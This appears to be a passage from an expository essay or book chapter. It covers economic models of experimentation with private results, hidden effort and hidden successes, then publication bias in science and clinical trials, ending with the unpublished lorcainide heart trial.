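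In the running example, keeping results private wastes many trials. If a hundred parties shared their results, one trial each would settle the question almost beyond doubt, because the chance of a good option failing a hundred times in a row is about one in five billion. With private results, no party leaves before its fifth failure, so a bad option gets at least 500 trials.

Large groups learn much faster in Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille's model because many members get a result bad enough to make them leave immediately. Murto and Välimäki's model better fits research in which one failed trial is weak evidence and nobody gives up until several have failed.

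### Why nobody can watch for free

When exit is irreversible, a party can't free-ride in the usual way, by pausing during the other's trial and returning if the trial succeeds. A party that has left may still hear of the other's success but can't use the news, so it has to keep running its own trials to benefit from the other's.

Suppose that both parties in the running example can see every result and move at the same time. After six failures their belief is 0.208. If each ran another trial, it would cost a party 0.58 on average and bring it 0.67 in expected later profits, because a success by either would benefit both. If a party could pause for that round and come back, it would expect to get 0.37 without running a trial, so it would rather pause. If leaving is final, a party that leaves gets zero, so it runs the trial for a net gain of 0.09. The parties can therefore reach the planner's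 eight trials without any threats. They could also stop after six, because neither would want to continue alone.

Heidhues and colleagues note that honest reports could achieve the same outcome when results are private. Neither party gains by lying, because each wants to run trials above the planner's cut-off as long as the other does, and wants to stop below it even if the other would continue.

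In this setting, exchanging results could cut the ten trials to eight. Without this exchange, the parties can still wait for each other to leave. But unlike ordinary free-riders, they keep running trials while they wait, so they tend to experiment too much rather than too little.

### The survivor's curse

In Moscarini and Squintani's model, two firms compete for a prize that only one can win, so neither would volunteer its evidence. Each firm gets one private signal about how promising the project is before the race begins. After that, it sees only whether the other firm has quit or won. Both grow more pessimistic as time passes without a success. In the equilibria Moscarini and Squintani study, a firm with a better signal stays longer, so the date it quits reveals its signal.

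Suppose that signals are grades from 1 to 10, all equally likely, and that a rival with a 5 or below would already have quit. A rival still in the race has a grade between 6 and 10, which averages 8. If it is the next to quit, its grade must have been a 6. The remaining firm was counting on about an 8, so if it was already close to giving up, it now leaves immediately and regrets not having left earlier. Moscarini and Squintani call this the survivor's curse.

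A firm can also regret quitting if its rival carries on, because it learns that the rival, which now knows both signals, still finds the project worthwhile. Moscarini and Squintani call this the quitter's curse, and note that the two curses push total research in opposite directions. In an earlier draft, *Competitive Experimentation with Private Information* (2007), they find that firms spend too little on research overall if the planner is impatient enough, because firms with poor signals leave too soon.

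A final exit is hard to fake, because a firm that quit to discourage its rival would also give up the prize. Visible exits would also remove much of the secrecy in Akcigit and Liu's model, since a firm that left the risky line of research before the deadline would reveal that it had hit a dead end. To hide this, it would have to keep paying for research it knew was worthless.

### What an outsider can infer from a quiet withdrawal

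In the running example, an exit proves that a party has had no success, but an observer can't tell how many trials failed without also knowing the party's costs and patience. If each trial cost 1.2 instead of 1, a party on its own would give up after three failures instead of five.

Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille point out that a rival's exit can even be good news at some dates, because it shows that the rival's earlier results were good enough for it to stay until then.

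When several firms withdraw together, an outsider may count the same bad news twice. A firm hit by the survivor's curse may have had a fairly good signal of its own and left only because its rival did. Moscarini and Squintani suggest using joint exits to test whether firms relied on private evidence about the same project. If all evidence were public, firms with different costs would almost always quit at different times, so when they quit together, they were probably relying on private evidence.

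Their example is the "fifth generation" computer, which teams in Japan, the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe pursued in the 1980s and abandoned in the early 1990s. But they also say that the few machines the teams built failed commercially. Those failures were public, so they could have ended several programmes at once without any private evidence.

A party may also leave for reasons unrelated to its results, such as a lack of money. Suppose an outsider with a belief of 0.5 sees a party from the running example withdraw after five trials. If only failure could explain the exit, the outsider's belief would fall to 0.247 and it wouldn't start any trials. If there was a 50% chance that the party would have had to leave then regardless of its results, the belief would fall only to 0.399. The outsider would then run up to three trials of its own, which it wouldn't have run if the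 party had reported its five failures.

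## Hidden effort and delay in joint projects

*Collaborating* (Bonatti and Hörner, 2011) studies a team working on a shared project that may be impossible. If anyone succeeds, everyone knows at once and gets the same reward. But each member's effort is hidden, so the others can't tell whether that member is trying at all. By contrast, when a party withdraws for good, outsiders know that it has stopped running trials.

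Here the parties see each other's results but not their effort, the reverse of the model in which they see each other's choices but not their results. Hörner and Skrzypacz give the example of collaborators who work in different places and share a Dropbox folder. A solution appears in the folder as soon as someone finds it, but the folder doesn't record how many hours anyone has worked.

### How much each member works

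The team has $n$ members, and member $i$ works a share $u_i$ of full time. Full-time work costs a member $c$ a year. If the project is feasible, each full-time member succeeds at rate $\lambda$, and if it isn't, nobody ever succeeds. A success ends the project and is worth $h$ to every member, whoever achieved it. Members discount the future at rate $r$.

Let $p$ be the belief that the project is feasible and $q$ the probability that nobody has succeeded yet. Member $i$ expects a payoff of

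$$\int_0^\infty e^{-rt}\,q_t\Bigl(p_t\lambda h\sum_j u_{j,t}-c\,u_{i,t}\Bigr)dt.$$

The reward depends on everyone's work, while the cost depends only on the member's own. As long as nobody succeeds, the belief falls at a speed that depends on the team's total effort:

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\lambda p(1-p)\sum_j u_j.$$

Suppose a member considers putting off a little work for a moment. The work has an expected net return of $p\lambda h-c$ per unit, so the delay costs $r(p\lambda h-c)$ in lost interest. But a teammate may succeed in the meantime, and then the member gets the reward without doing the work. If the others each work $u$, this happens at rate $p\lambda(n-1)u$ and saves $c$. In the symmetric equilibrium the two effects balance:

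$$r(p\lambda h-c)=c\,p\lambda(n-1)u.$$

If teammates worked harder than this, each member would rather wait for them, and if they worked less, each would rather get on with the job. Solving for effort gives

$$u=\frac{r}{\lambda(n-1)}\left(\frac{\lambda h}{c}-\frac1p\right),$$

provided that this is no more than full time.

To see how effort changes over time, let $x=(1-p)/p$ be the odds against the project, with starting value $x_0$, and let $A=\lambda h/c-1$. Then

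$$x(t)=\frac{A}{1+(A/x_0-1)\,e^{-nrAt/(n-1)}}.$$

For example, suppose full-time work costs 1 a year and a success is worth 20 to each member. A feasible project takes one full-time person five years on average, so $\lambda=0.2$. The discount rate is 5% a year and the prior is 0.5. The table shows what happens while nobody succeeds. Effort is measured as a share of full time, and the combined figures are measured in full-time workers.

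| Years | Two members: belief | Effort each | Combined | Four members: belief | Effort each | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 17% | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 39% | 0.78 | 0.44 | 14% | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 23% | 0.46 | 0.37 | 11% | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 7% | 0.14 | 0.30 | 5% | 0.21 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.4% | 0.01 | 0.26 | 1% | 0.04 |

Members' effort shrinks but never stops. As their belief approaches $c/(\lambda h)$, here 0.25, a unit of work is barely worth doing, so a member loses almost nothing by delaying it. Members therefore keep working only if they expect very little work from each other. The less they work, the more slowly their belief falls, so it never reaches 0.25.

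A person working alone would work full time for about 5.5 years without success before giving up, also at a belief of 0.25. A team of any size eventually does the same 5.5 person-years of work if nobody succeeds. It therefore has the same two-thirds chance of completing a feasible project, but it takes longer. Successful projects take an average of 2.3 years for a person alone, 3.3 years for a team of two and 5 years for a team of four. Members of a larger team have more teammates to wait for, and this slows the project more than the extra people speed it up.

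A planner would have two members work full time for up to 4.9 years, which would complete 86% of feasible projects. Four members would work for up to 3.4 years and complete 93%.

Joining a larger team still benefits each member, because the others share the cost. A member's expected payoff is 2.08 alone, 3.88 in a team of two and 4.49 in a team of four. Under the planner, it would be 4.75 in a team of two and 6.77 in a team of four, so the larger team falls further short of the payoff it could achieve.

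### Why seeing each other's effort can make things worse

Suppose one of two members does nothing for the first two years while the other follows the equilibrium path. The working member assumes that both have worked, so its belief has fallen to 0.41. The idle member knows that they have made only half as many attempts, so its belief is 0.46. Both still think the skipped work is worth doing, the idle member more so. Bonatti and Hörner therefore describe the problem as procrastination as well as free-riding, because a member can put work off without giving up on it.

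The idle member's optimism also limits the damage, because it gives that member a reason to start working again. And the partner doesn't work harder to compensate, because it doesn't know about the idleness.

If effort were visible, the partner would see that the two of them had made fewer attempts, and its belief would also be 0.46. It would then work harder than if both had been working all along. Hörner and Skrzypacz explain that this response makes visible shirking more attractive.

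The effect is large in the example. In the symmetric equilibrium with visible effort where members respond only to their shared belief, two members each start at 11% of full time instead of 50%. Each expects a payoff of 2.25 instead of 3.88, which is barely more than the 2.08 from working alone.

This comparison leaves out threats. If members could respond to past shirking itself, they might agree to stop working whenever someone shirked, but they would need to see each other's effort to carry out that threat. Bonatti and Hörner therefore conclude only that better monitoring doesn't necessarily help, not that it always hurts.

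### What a deadline does

Members put work off because they can still do it later. A deadline takes away that option. In the example with two members, the longest deadline that keeps both working full time from the start is about 2.3 years. With a later deadline, they would work less than full time at first.

The 2.3-year deadline lowers the chance of completing a feasible project from 67% to 60%. But successes come after one year on average instead of 3.3, and each member's expected payoff rises slightly, from 3.88 to 3.92. With four members, the corresponding deadline is just under a year and raises the payoff from 4.49 to 4.52.

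The team must also be able to enforce the deadline. When the 2.3 years are up, two members who have had no success have a belief of 0.29, so both would gain from continuing. If they expect an extension, they will start putting off work again.

Whether effort dwindles depends on the kind of project. In Bonatti and Hörner's model, past attempts only make the team more pessimistic. Külpmann (2025), in *Projects with uncertain requirements and deadlines*, studies teams that must complete an unknown total amount of work, with costs that rise more steeply the harder a member works. On some of these projects, past work makes success in the next period more likely, and members then work more if their teammates have already done a lot. Effort always rises just before the deadline, but the team's total work never exceeds the efficient amount.

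In *Observation delays in teams and effort cycles*, Gordon, Marlats and Ménager (2021) find that team members alternate between working as hard as they can and not working at all when they learn of each other's successes only after a delay.

### Hiding a success from a partner

In Campbell, Ederer and Spinnewijn's *Delay and Deadlines* (2014), two partners can hide a success from each other, unlike the members of Bonatti and Hörner's team. The paper gives the example of entrepreneurs trying to raise money for a joint venture, who each know only how much they have raised themselves.

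The project is certain to be feasible. Each success adds to its value, but the second adds less than the first. Either partner can end the work at any time by carrying out the project with whatever they have. A partner can prove a success but can't prove that it hasn't had one.

Suppose the first success is worth 10 to each partner and the second is worth 4. Full-time work costs 1 a week and produces successes at a rate of 0.2 a week. Each week of delay costs each partner another 0.1. Working towards the first success brings a partner 2 a week on average, which is more than the work costs. Working towards the second brings a partner only 0.8, so once both know of a success, neither will keep working. The pair would still benefit from work towards a second success, because together they would gain 1.6 a week for a cost of 1.

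A partner who succeeds therefore has a reason not to disclose it. The other partner, believing the project may still have no successes, keeps working and may produce the second one.

With a deadline of nine weeks, a partner without a success works full time until the end, while one with a success stops working and keeps quiet about it. By the last day, each thinks there is a five-in-six chance that the other has succeeded. Another week's work would then have an expected return of $\tfrac16\times2+\tfrac56\times0.8=1$, which equals its cost. If the deadline were later, the partners would not work full time throughout.

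Each partner's expected payoff is 7.4 with this deadline. If successes were public, it could not exceed 5.0 under any deadline, because the partners would free-ride, each working only 10% of full time until the deadline was near. A planner could achieve 8.5. Campbell and colleagues prove that private successes always give a higher payoff than public ones if the deadline is set optimally. Success is worth more to a partner who can hide it and benefit from the other's work, so both try harder to achieve it.

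Partners also waste time when they hide their successes. In the example, there is a 69% chance that both partners succeed before the deadline. They then sit idle, each hoping for a success the other has already had.

The benefit of silence disappears if the deadline is far enough away. With more than about 33 weeks to go, a partner who succeeds announces it immediately, because they would lose too much by waiting that long. The partners then work as little as they would if successes were public, and their expected payoff falls back to 5.0. Public successes are better if the deadline is very close and a second success would leave the pair worse off.

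Deadlines help for different reasons in the two models. In Bonatti and Hörner's model, the team learns too slowly whether its project is feasible, and a deadline speeds up that learning. In Campbell and colleagues' model, the partners already know that their project is feasible, and a deadline helps them because it is combined with their silence about successes. If successes were public, a deadline could only make them worse off.

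Their result therefore supports letting partners hide successes for a limited time. It does not support hiding failures, because a partner who knew that the other had failed would, if anything, work harder.

### Staying on a project known to be bad

A partner may also hide bad news. Guo and Roesler (2016), in *Private Learning and Exit Decisions in Collaboration*, extend Bonatti and Hörner's model so that a partner can privately discover that the project is bad. A bad project may still succeed, but too rarely to be worth the effort. Their example is a co-author who discovers that a research problem may be intractable.

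A co-author who has learned bad news about the project could leave and take up something else, but leaving would reveal the news and the other would leave too. By staying without working, the informed co-author may still share in a lucky success. In Guo and Roesler's equilibrium, informed members at first never leave, then leave at random dates, and finally leave as soon as they learn the bad news. In the first phase, an uninformed member may work harder over time to make up for a partner who may have stopped.

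Guo and Roesler's members are partners, unlike Akcigit and Liu's rival firms, yet they still hide bad news from each other because they want a share of whatever the other achieves. So removing rivalry isn't always enough to make parties disclose their failures. Guo and Roesler find that making the alternative project more attractive improves the collaboration, because informed members then leave sooner. But for Akcigit and Liu's firms, a more valuable safe line gives each a stronger reason to keep its rival away from that line.

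### Hidden trials with public breakdowns

In some trials, an accident shows that an option is bad, rather than a success showing that it is good. *Learning to Disagree in a Game of Experimentation* (Bonatti and Hörner, 2017) studies parties who can secretly switch from a safe technology to a cheaper one that may be dangerous. If the cheaper technology is dangerous, each user has occasional breakdowns that everyone can see. The first breakdown proves the danger, and all parties return to the safe technology.

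The parties don't share a reward or bear the losses from each other's breakdowns, but each would like to free-ride on the others' trials. As long as nobody has a breakdown, they grow more confident in the new technology.

Suppose two parties have a prior of 0.5 that a new technology is good, with values adapted from one of the 2016 version's examples. The safe technology costs 1 a year. The new one costs nothing if it is good, but if it is bad, each user has an average of one breakdown a year, and each breakdown costs 5. The discount rate is 10% a year. A planner would have both parties switch to the new technology immediately.

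Without a planner, the parties can't settle on fixed dates. If A switched today, B would wait about nine months to see whether A had a breakdown. But if B were to switch in nine months, A would rather wait and learn from B, switching only after about a year and a half. So each picks its date at random. In the equilibrium, a party switches immediately with probability 17.5%, on some date during the next 2.6 years with probability 57.5%, and at 2.6 years with probability 25%.

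Bonatti and Hörner show that compromising by using the new technology for only part of the work is never a party's best choice. A party that tries the new technology and has no breakdown grows more confident and wants to use it more.

As a result, parties with the same public information come to disagree. Suppose 2.6 years pass without a breakdown. A party that switched on the first day now puts the probability that the technology is good at 97%. A party that hasn't switched yet puts it at only 68%, because it doesn't know whether the other party has tried the technology or has also waited.

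Hiding the switch also raises costs. Each party's expected cost, expressed as a constant yearly amount, is 0.60 under the planner, 0.61 in the symmetric equilibrium with visible choices, 0.65 with hidden choices and 0.68 for a party on its own. With hidden choices, the cost stays at 0.65 regardless of the number of parties, since each new party also waits for the others. These figures include only the parties' own costs. If breakdowns also hurt bystanders, the planner might not want anyone to switch.

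When the new technology might break down, letting parties see each other's choices helps through the encouragement effect, because each trial without a breakdown makes the others more willing to try it. In the team project, visible effort without a success discourages everyone else. So whether parties should see each other's trials depends on whether an uneventful trial is good or bad news.

The delay in the team project also depends on the shared reward. Bonatti and Hörner note that if parties waiting for a public success shared only information, hiding their trials would remove the delay. Each would experiment at full speed until its belief reached the cut-off at which a party working alone would stop. Parties with visible trials approach that cut-off more and more slowly.

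Parties waiting for breakdowns have remedies besides making choices public. Bonatti and Hörner show that an intermediary could lower costs by privately advising each party when to switch, so that they switched closer together. In a working paper, they also find that a well-designed insurance scheme would lead to the planner's outcome whether or not choices were visible. Under this scheme, the other parties would partly compensate a party that had a breakdown.

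### How to read a clean record

In these models, an outsider sees every success and breakdown but can't interpret their absence without knowing how many trials were run.

Suppose an outsider knows that two people have worked on the team project for five years without success. If the outsider assumes that both worked full time, its belief that the project can succeed falls from 0.5 to 0.12, and it won't try the project itself. But in the equilibrium, the two have done only 3.6 person-years of work, not ten. The correct belief is therefore 0.33, which is high enough for an outsider with the same costs and rewards to start work.

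With breakdowns, the same mistake of assuming that both parties used the technology from the start makes an outsider too confident that it is good. After 2.6 years without a breakdown, an outsider who made this mistake would be more than 99% sure. One who allowed for the random dates at which the parties switch to the technology would be 81% sure, and one who knew that neither had switched yet would still be at 50%.

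Asking the parties how much they have tried may not help, because each would like to influence what the others do next. In the team project, a member has a reason to understate its own effort, because its teammates will work harder if they believe that there have been few attempts so far. In the model with breakdowns, a party has a reason to exaggerate how long it has used the new technology without trouble, because the others will then start testing it too.

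Records of use kept by someone else would be more reliable. Bonatti and Hörner point to the US Food and Drug Administration's system for identifying medical devices, which provides information on both outcomes and how intensively a device is used. A hospital can then tell whether a device with no reported failures has been used safely in thousands of patients or has hardly been used at all.

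## Unpublished failures in science

Readers of scientific journals can see which studies worked, but not how many others scientists ran. Psychologists call this the file drawer problem, after Robert Rosenthal's 1979 paper *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results*. A hospital has much the same problem when it considers a device with no reported failures.

Most unpublished studies have null results: the data didn't support the hypothesis, usually because the effect wasn't statistically significant. By convention, an effect is significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. So when scientists look for an effect that doesn't exist, about one study in 20 gets a significant result anyway. Rosenthal described an "extreme view" in which the journals contain only these false positives and researchers' file drawers contain the other 95% of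 studies.

### How many hidden studies would overturn a finding?

Rosenthal couldn't count the hidden studies, so he calculated how many it would take to overturn a published finding. Each study gets a score $Z$, the number of standard errors by which its result differs from no effect. The combined score of $k$ studies is $\sum Z/\sqrt{k}$. If only effects in the predicted direction count, a combined score above 1.645 is statistically significant.

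Now add $X$ hidden studies whose scores average zero. They leave the sum unchanged but increase the number of studies, so the finding stops being significant when

$$\frac{\sum Z}{\sqrt{k+X}}=1.645,\qquad\text{or}\qquad X=\frac{(\sum Z)^2}{2.706}-k.$$

For 20 published studies that each score 2, this gives about 571 hidden studies. A reader who doubts that so many exist might conclude that the effect is real.

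The main criticism is of the assumption that the hidden studies average zero. Iyengar and Greenhouse objected to it in 1988, as *A Generalized Publication Bias Model* (2008) recounts, and *Publication Bias (The "File-Drawer Problem") in Scientific Inference* develops the point. If there is no effect, the scores of all studies together average zero, so once journals have published the highest scores, the rest must average less than zero. If journals publish everything above 1.645, the hidden studies average about −0.11. Each hidden study then lowers the combined score, and about 163 are enough to overturn the finding.

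The error can make a false finding look safe. In the extreme view, 20 false positives would come from about 400 studies, leaving 380 in file drawers. Rosenthal's formula requires far more, 571, but 380 is more than twice the corrected number. The figure from his formula also grows roughly with the square of the number of publications, so a large collection of false positives looks safer than a small one.

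### Following experiments from start to finish

A more direct method is to start with a complete list of studies and find out what happened to each. *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) did this with TESS, a US programme that runs survey experiments on nationally representative samples of adults. Researchers compete for a place, and reviewers check each proposal in advance, so a null result is unlikely to mean that the study was poor or too small.

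Franco and colleagues searched for papers from the experiments that TESS ran between 2002 and 2012, and emailed the researchers behind more than 100 experiments they couldn't trace. They could classify the results of 221 of the 249 experiments, relying on the researchers' own descriptions. They called results "strong" if the tests supported all or most of the hypotheses.

| Result | Experiments | Never written up | Written up, not published | Published |
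|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null | 48 | 31 (65%) | 7 (15%) | 10 (21%) |
| Mixed | 82 | 10 (12%) | 32 (39%) | 40 (49%) |
| Strong | 91 | 4 (4%) | 31 (34%) | 56 (62%) |

Researchers never submitted most of their null results to a journal. Once written, papers with null results were published almost as often as papers with strong ones (59% versus 64%). These similar rates don't rule out bias by journals, because researchers may have written up only the null results they thought a journal would accept.

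### Why scientists leave failures unpublished

Franco and colleagues received detailed explanations from 26 researchers who hadn't written up their null results. Fifteen believed that a null result had no chance of publication, even if they found it interesting. Nine had made it a low priority and moved on to other work. The other two later published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller samples of people who were easier to recruit. None mentioned hiding a result from a competitor, although a researcher with that motive might not admit it.

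Medical and health researchers give similar reasons. Song, Loke and Hooper (2014), in *Why Are Medical and Health-Related Studies Not Being Published?*, reviewed 54 surveys of investigators. In the median survey, investigators had never submitted 85% of their unpublished studies to a journal. They blamed lack of time or low priority for 33%, negative or unimportant results for 12%, fear of rejection for 12% and actual rejection for only 6%. Problems with sponsors or funders accounted for 9%, but only four surveys measured this, with figures from 5% to 24%.

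Some companies keep their failures secret. Bruckner, Wieschowski and colleagues (2022), in *Measurement challenges and causes of incomplete results reporting of biomedical animal studies*, interviewed 18 experts, most of them animal researchers in Germany. One said that a company that buys a study from a contractor may shelve an unwelcome result and have other contractors repeat the work until one of them gets the result the company wants. Such a company knows about the failure when it pays for the repetition, and hides it from whoever will judge its product.

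Most scientists with null results seem to differ from the firms Akcigit and Liu describe, which hide dead ends because they gain when a rival wastes time on them. The scientists would lose nothing if a colleague learned of the failure, but publishing it in a journal takes weeks or months of work and brings them little benefit.

This makes the problem easier to fix, since a modest reward or penalty may be enough. Song and colleagues give the example of Britain's Health Technology Assessment programme, which has its own journal and withholds 10% of a study's funding until the full report appears. After 2002, 98% of the studies it funded were published.

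### When journals decide before seeing the results

Registered reports remove the fear that a journal will reject a null result. Reviewers judge the question and the methods before the scientist collects any data, and the journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the study finds.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. They looked at the first hypothesis in each paper. The results supported it in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

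Unpublished null results probably don't explain the whole gap. Suppose psychologists who write ordinary papers also get positive results 44% of the time. Then 96% of published results would be positive only if null results were about 3% as likely to be published as positive ones. In Franco and colleagues' data, null results were about a third as likely to be published as strong ones, which would raise the positive share only to about 70%. Selection against null results may be stronger in ordinary psychology than in TESS, where researchers had already put a lot of work into winning a place.

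But the gap could have other causes. Researchers might choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses, or to check earlier findings they doubt. And researchers writing ordinary papers can try several analyses and report the one that gave a positive result, which turns a null result into a false positive instead of hiding it. Scheel and colleagues consider it plausible that registered reports reduce publication bias, false positives of this kind, or both.

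### How many null results appear now?

The largest recent survey suggests that most researchers with null results still don't publish them. Springer Nature (2025), in *The state of null results*, analysed answers from 11,069 researchers in 166 countries. Of the 7,057 it counted as having obtained null results, 68% had shared some in some form, but only 30% had submitted a paper based mainly on null results to a journal. For 17%, a journal had accepted the most recent such paper.

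That 17% is close to Franco and colleagues' 21%, but it is a share of researchers, not results. Someone with five null results could be included after publishing just one, so the share of null results that are published may well be lower. The respondents also came from the publisher's audience, and people interested in the subject were probably more likely to answer.

Journals had accepted 58% of the most recent papers that respondents submitted. Yet among respondents who thought sharing null results was important but had never tried it, 69% worried that a journal would be unlikely to accept such results. These respondents may be too pessimistic, or those who did submit may have had better papers.

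Journals do little to reassure researchers who have null results. *Ending publication bias* (Curry, Mercado-Lara and colleagues, 2025) cites a US government research institute's analysis of 215 neuroscience journals. Of these, 180 did not explicitly welcome null studies, and only 14 appeared to accept them without extra conditions, such as stronger evidence than a positive study would need.

Computational research has a similar pattern. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) describes a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 82 articles on using machine learning to solve equations of fluid flow. In 93% of the articles, the authors said their method beat the standard ones, but 79% of those claims relied on comparisons with weak versions of them. Figures like these suggest that failures go unpublished, but they don't show how many.

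Curry and colleagues also report some dissent. Fanelli warns against assuming that the problem is equally serious everywhere, because many fields lack evidence. Silvertown and Conway argue that critics overstate the harm because further research eventually exposes many false positives. Their argument is somewhat reassuring about false claims but less so about repeated failures, because the further research also costs money.

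### The cost of repeating a failure

Suppose that teams try a false idea one after another, and that each failure becomes public with probability $q$. The teams stop when they hear of a failure. The chance that the news first comes out after attempt $n$ is $q(1-q)^{n-1}$, so the expected number of failed attempts is

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} n\,q(1-q)^{n-1}=\frac1q.$$

Franco and colleagues' publication rate for null results gives a $q$ of about 0.2, so a false idea is attempted five times on average, and four of those attempts are repeats. The chance of more than five attempts is 33%, and the chance of more than ten is 11%. Greater openness saves the most attempts when $q$ is low. Raising $q$ from 0.2 to 0.4 would save 2.5 attempts per false idea, while raising it from 0.8 to 1 would save only 0.25.

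The calculation assumes that new teams keep coming. If only three teams would ever try the idea, they would make 2.4 attempts on average. It also assumes that each team finishes, and that any news of its failure gets out, before the next one starts. Teams that work at the same time can't learn of each other's failures soon enough to skip their own attempts.

Whether the next team hears of a failure also matters. One physicist told Springer Nature that a null result was published in the fourth journal the group tried, and that colleagues still described the disproved idea as "plausible but untested". For that idea, $q$ was lower than the publication rate suggests. Word of mouth raises $q$, and 32% of the respondents with null results had told individual researchers in their field. If private conversations raised $q$ to 0.5, the expected number of attempts would fall to two.

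The formula also leaves out false positives. If 5% of attempts succeed by chance, and journals publish strong and null results at the rates Franco and colleagues found, the first published result on a false idea has a 13% chance of being a false positive. Other teams might then take up the idea instead of dropping it.

The most doubtful assumption is that one published failure is enough to stop everyone. *The Certainty Bound* (2026) models psychology before recent reforms as a field in which 10% of tested ideas are true and a study detects a true effect 35% of the time. With these values, a null result is correct 93% of the time and a significant result 44% of the time. The paper concludes that null results are more informative than significant ones in such fields.

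But 90% of the ideas were false to begin with, so a null result lowers the probability that an idea is true only from 10% to 7%, while a significant result raises it to 44%. A second team could reasonably try the idea again after one null result, just as the parties in the running example continue after their first failure. If teams gave up only after two published failures, the expected number of attempts would double to ten.

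Repetition is wasteful when teams start without the evidence that earlier teams gathered. After five published null results, a sixth team in this field would put the probability that the idea is true at less than 2%. If all five results were unpublished, the team would still start at 10%. The parties in Heidhues and colleagues' model gain by keeping results private for a while because they agree to reveal everything before deciding whether to stop, but scientists have no such agreement about unpublished results.

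### Can it be efficient to publish selectively?

Null results are common, and each one takes time to write up, review and read. *Why Selective Publication of Statistically Significant Results Can Be Effective* (de Winter and Happee, 2013) argues that readers can learn more per paper from a literature that omits most null results.

In one simulation, scientists repeatedly measured the same effect, with 50 people in each study and a true effect of 0.3 standard deviations. Under selective publication, they published a result only if it differed significantly from the average of everything published so far. The early papers swung from one extreme to the other, but each corrected the errors of the ones before. After 40 publications, the average was as close to the true effect as it was after 68 publications when scientists published everything.

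But scientists had to run about 704 studies to produce those 40 papers. As the published average approaches the truth, only one study in 20 differs from it significantly, so each new paper takes 20 studies. This is the $1/q$ calculation again, with $q = 0.05$.

The result also depends on scientists testing each finding against the current consensus. De Winter and Happee acknowledge that scientists in some fields may test against zero instead, in which case the published average would settle at about 0.4. They doubt that science corrects itself as well as their simulation assumes, so they "do not encourage selective publication".

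van Assen, van Aert and colleagues (2014), in *Why Publishing Everything Is More Effective than Selective Publishing*, reran the simulation and raised two objections. De Winter and Happee had measured accuracy across 5,000 simulated literatures, but a real scientist has only one to go on. Within a single literature of 40 papers, the standard error, which is the usual measure of uncertainty, was 0.051 under selective publication and 0.023 when everything appeared. The selective average is still closer to the truth, but scientists have less reason to trust it. They may also waste time trying to explain disagreements between papers that exist only because of the selection.

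The second objection, about cost, is more damaging. Selective publication saves 28 papers but requires 636 more studies to reach the same accuracy. It would be cheaper only if writing, reviewing and reading a paper cost about 23 times as much as running the study. That might be true of a quick analysis of existing data, but it is very unlikely for a study that takes a year in the laboratory.

When an effect doesn't exist, selective publication means that scientists run more studies and readers have more papers to read before it is ruled out. Van Assen and colleagues also simulated this case, with scientists continuing until the published evidence ruled out even a small effect. This took about four studies when scientists published everything, but about 114 studies and eight papers when they published selectively.

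*Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* models how scientific communities come to accept claims as true and finds no advantage in selective publication. In the model, the more negative results scientists publish, the fewer false claims the community accepts. But the model ignores the time and effort it takes to read results, which is the basis of the case for publishing selectively.

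In *Publication bias is bad for science if not necessarily scientists*, Heesen and Bright (2025) account for the time it takes to read studies. They imagine a scientist who knows exactly which results go unpublished and can correct for the omission. If she only needs to know whether an effect is positive or negative, she may prefer to read one striking result than many weak ones. Heesen and Bright prove that, however little time a study takes to read, a strict enough standard for publication makes her better off than if everything were published. The proof leaves out the money that other teams spend repeating unpublished work.

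Heesen and Bright still favour measures against publication bias, such as requiring scientists to register their studies in advance. Journalists and civil servants also use scientific results, and they are unlikely to know enough about what is missing to correct for it.

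## Unreported clinical trials and repeated risks to patients

Repeating a colleague's unpublished failure wastes time and money in psychology, and in drug trials it may also injure patients. Unreported trials are common. *Alltrials*, Goldacre's (2013) written evidence to the UK Parliament, cites a systematic review estimating that researchers publish only half of all trials and that trials with positive results are twice as likely to be published.

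In the running example with two parties taking turns, suppose each trial of a bad drug costs 1 to run and also does patients harm worth 1, which comes to light only later. The planner would then stop after four trials instead of seven. The parties ignore this harm, so they still run five trials if they share results and ten if they have no contact. Parties who share results therefore run one trial too many, whereas without the harm they ran two too few. Parties with no contact run six too many.

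### Ten deaths in a heart trial

Around 1980, many cardiologists believed that suppressing certain irregular heart rhythms (arrhythmias) after a heart attack would prevent deaths. A hospital team tested whether a new drug, lorcainide, suppressed them. *The effect of lorcainide on arrhythmias and survival in patients* (Cowley, Skene and colleagues, 1993) reported the results 13 years after the trial ended.

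John Hampton, the senior author, later described the trial for the James Lind Library, a website on the history of medical testing. The team wanted to recruit about 100 patients, which it thought would be enough to detect a 25% fall in serious arrhythmias but not a change in deaths. It excluded people with heart failure, low blood pressure or an arrhythmia that already needed treatment. Within an hour of admission, it randomly assigned each patient to take lorcainide or a placebo for up to six weeks. The people who analysed the heart recordings didn't know who had received which.

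Lorcainide reduced serious arrhythmias, but nine of the 48 patients who received it died, compared with one of the 47 on placebo.

The team wasn't worried, because about 10% of all the patients had died, roughly what it had expected, and the causes of death followed no pattern. The team also hadn't named deaths in advance as an outcome of the trial, and by the usual rules an unplanned finding was only a hypothesis for a later study to test.

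At a death rate of 10%, each group would have had about five deaths. Nine or more deaths in the lorcainide group would happen by chance about 5% of the time, and one or none in the placebo group about 4% of the time. But if the drug had no effect and ten patients were going to die anyway, random assignment would split the deaths this unevenly only about 1.5% of the time. The trial was therefore a real warning, but its estimate of the danger was unreliable. One more death on placebo would have halved the ratio of nine to one, and 27 patients had withdrawn from the follow-up.

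*The Lancet* rejected the paper immediately, and so did two or three cardiology journals. The manufacturer dropped lorcainide for commercial reasons unrelated to the trial, and the team moved on to drugs that dissolve blood clots. In 1993 someone remembered the study during a coffee break. The leading journals turned it down again, and the team found a publisher only after adding "publication bias" to the title.

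So nobody was hiding a dead end from a rival. The researchers tried to publish, and gave up when editors showed no interest.

### What earlier publication could have changed

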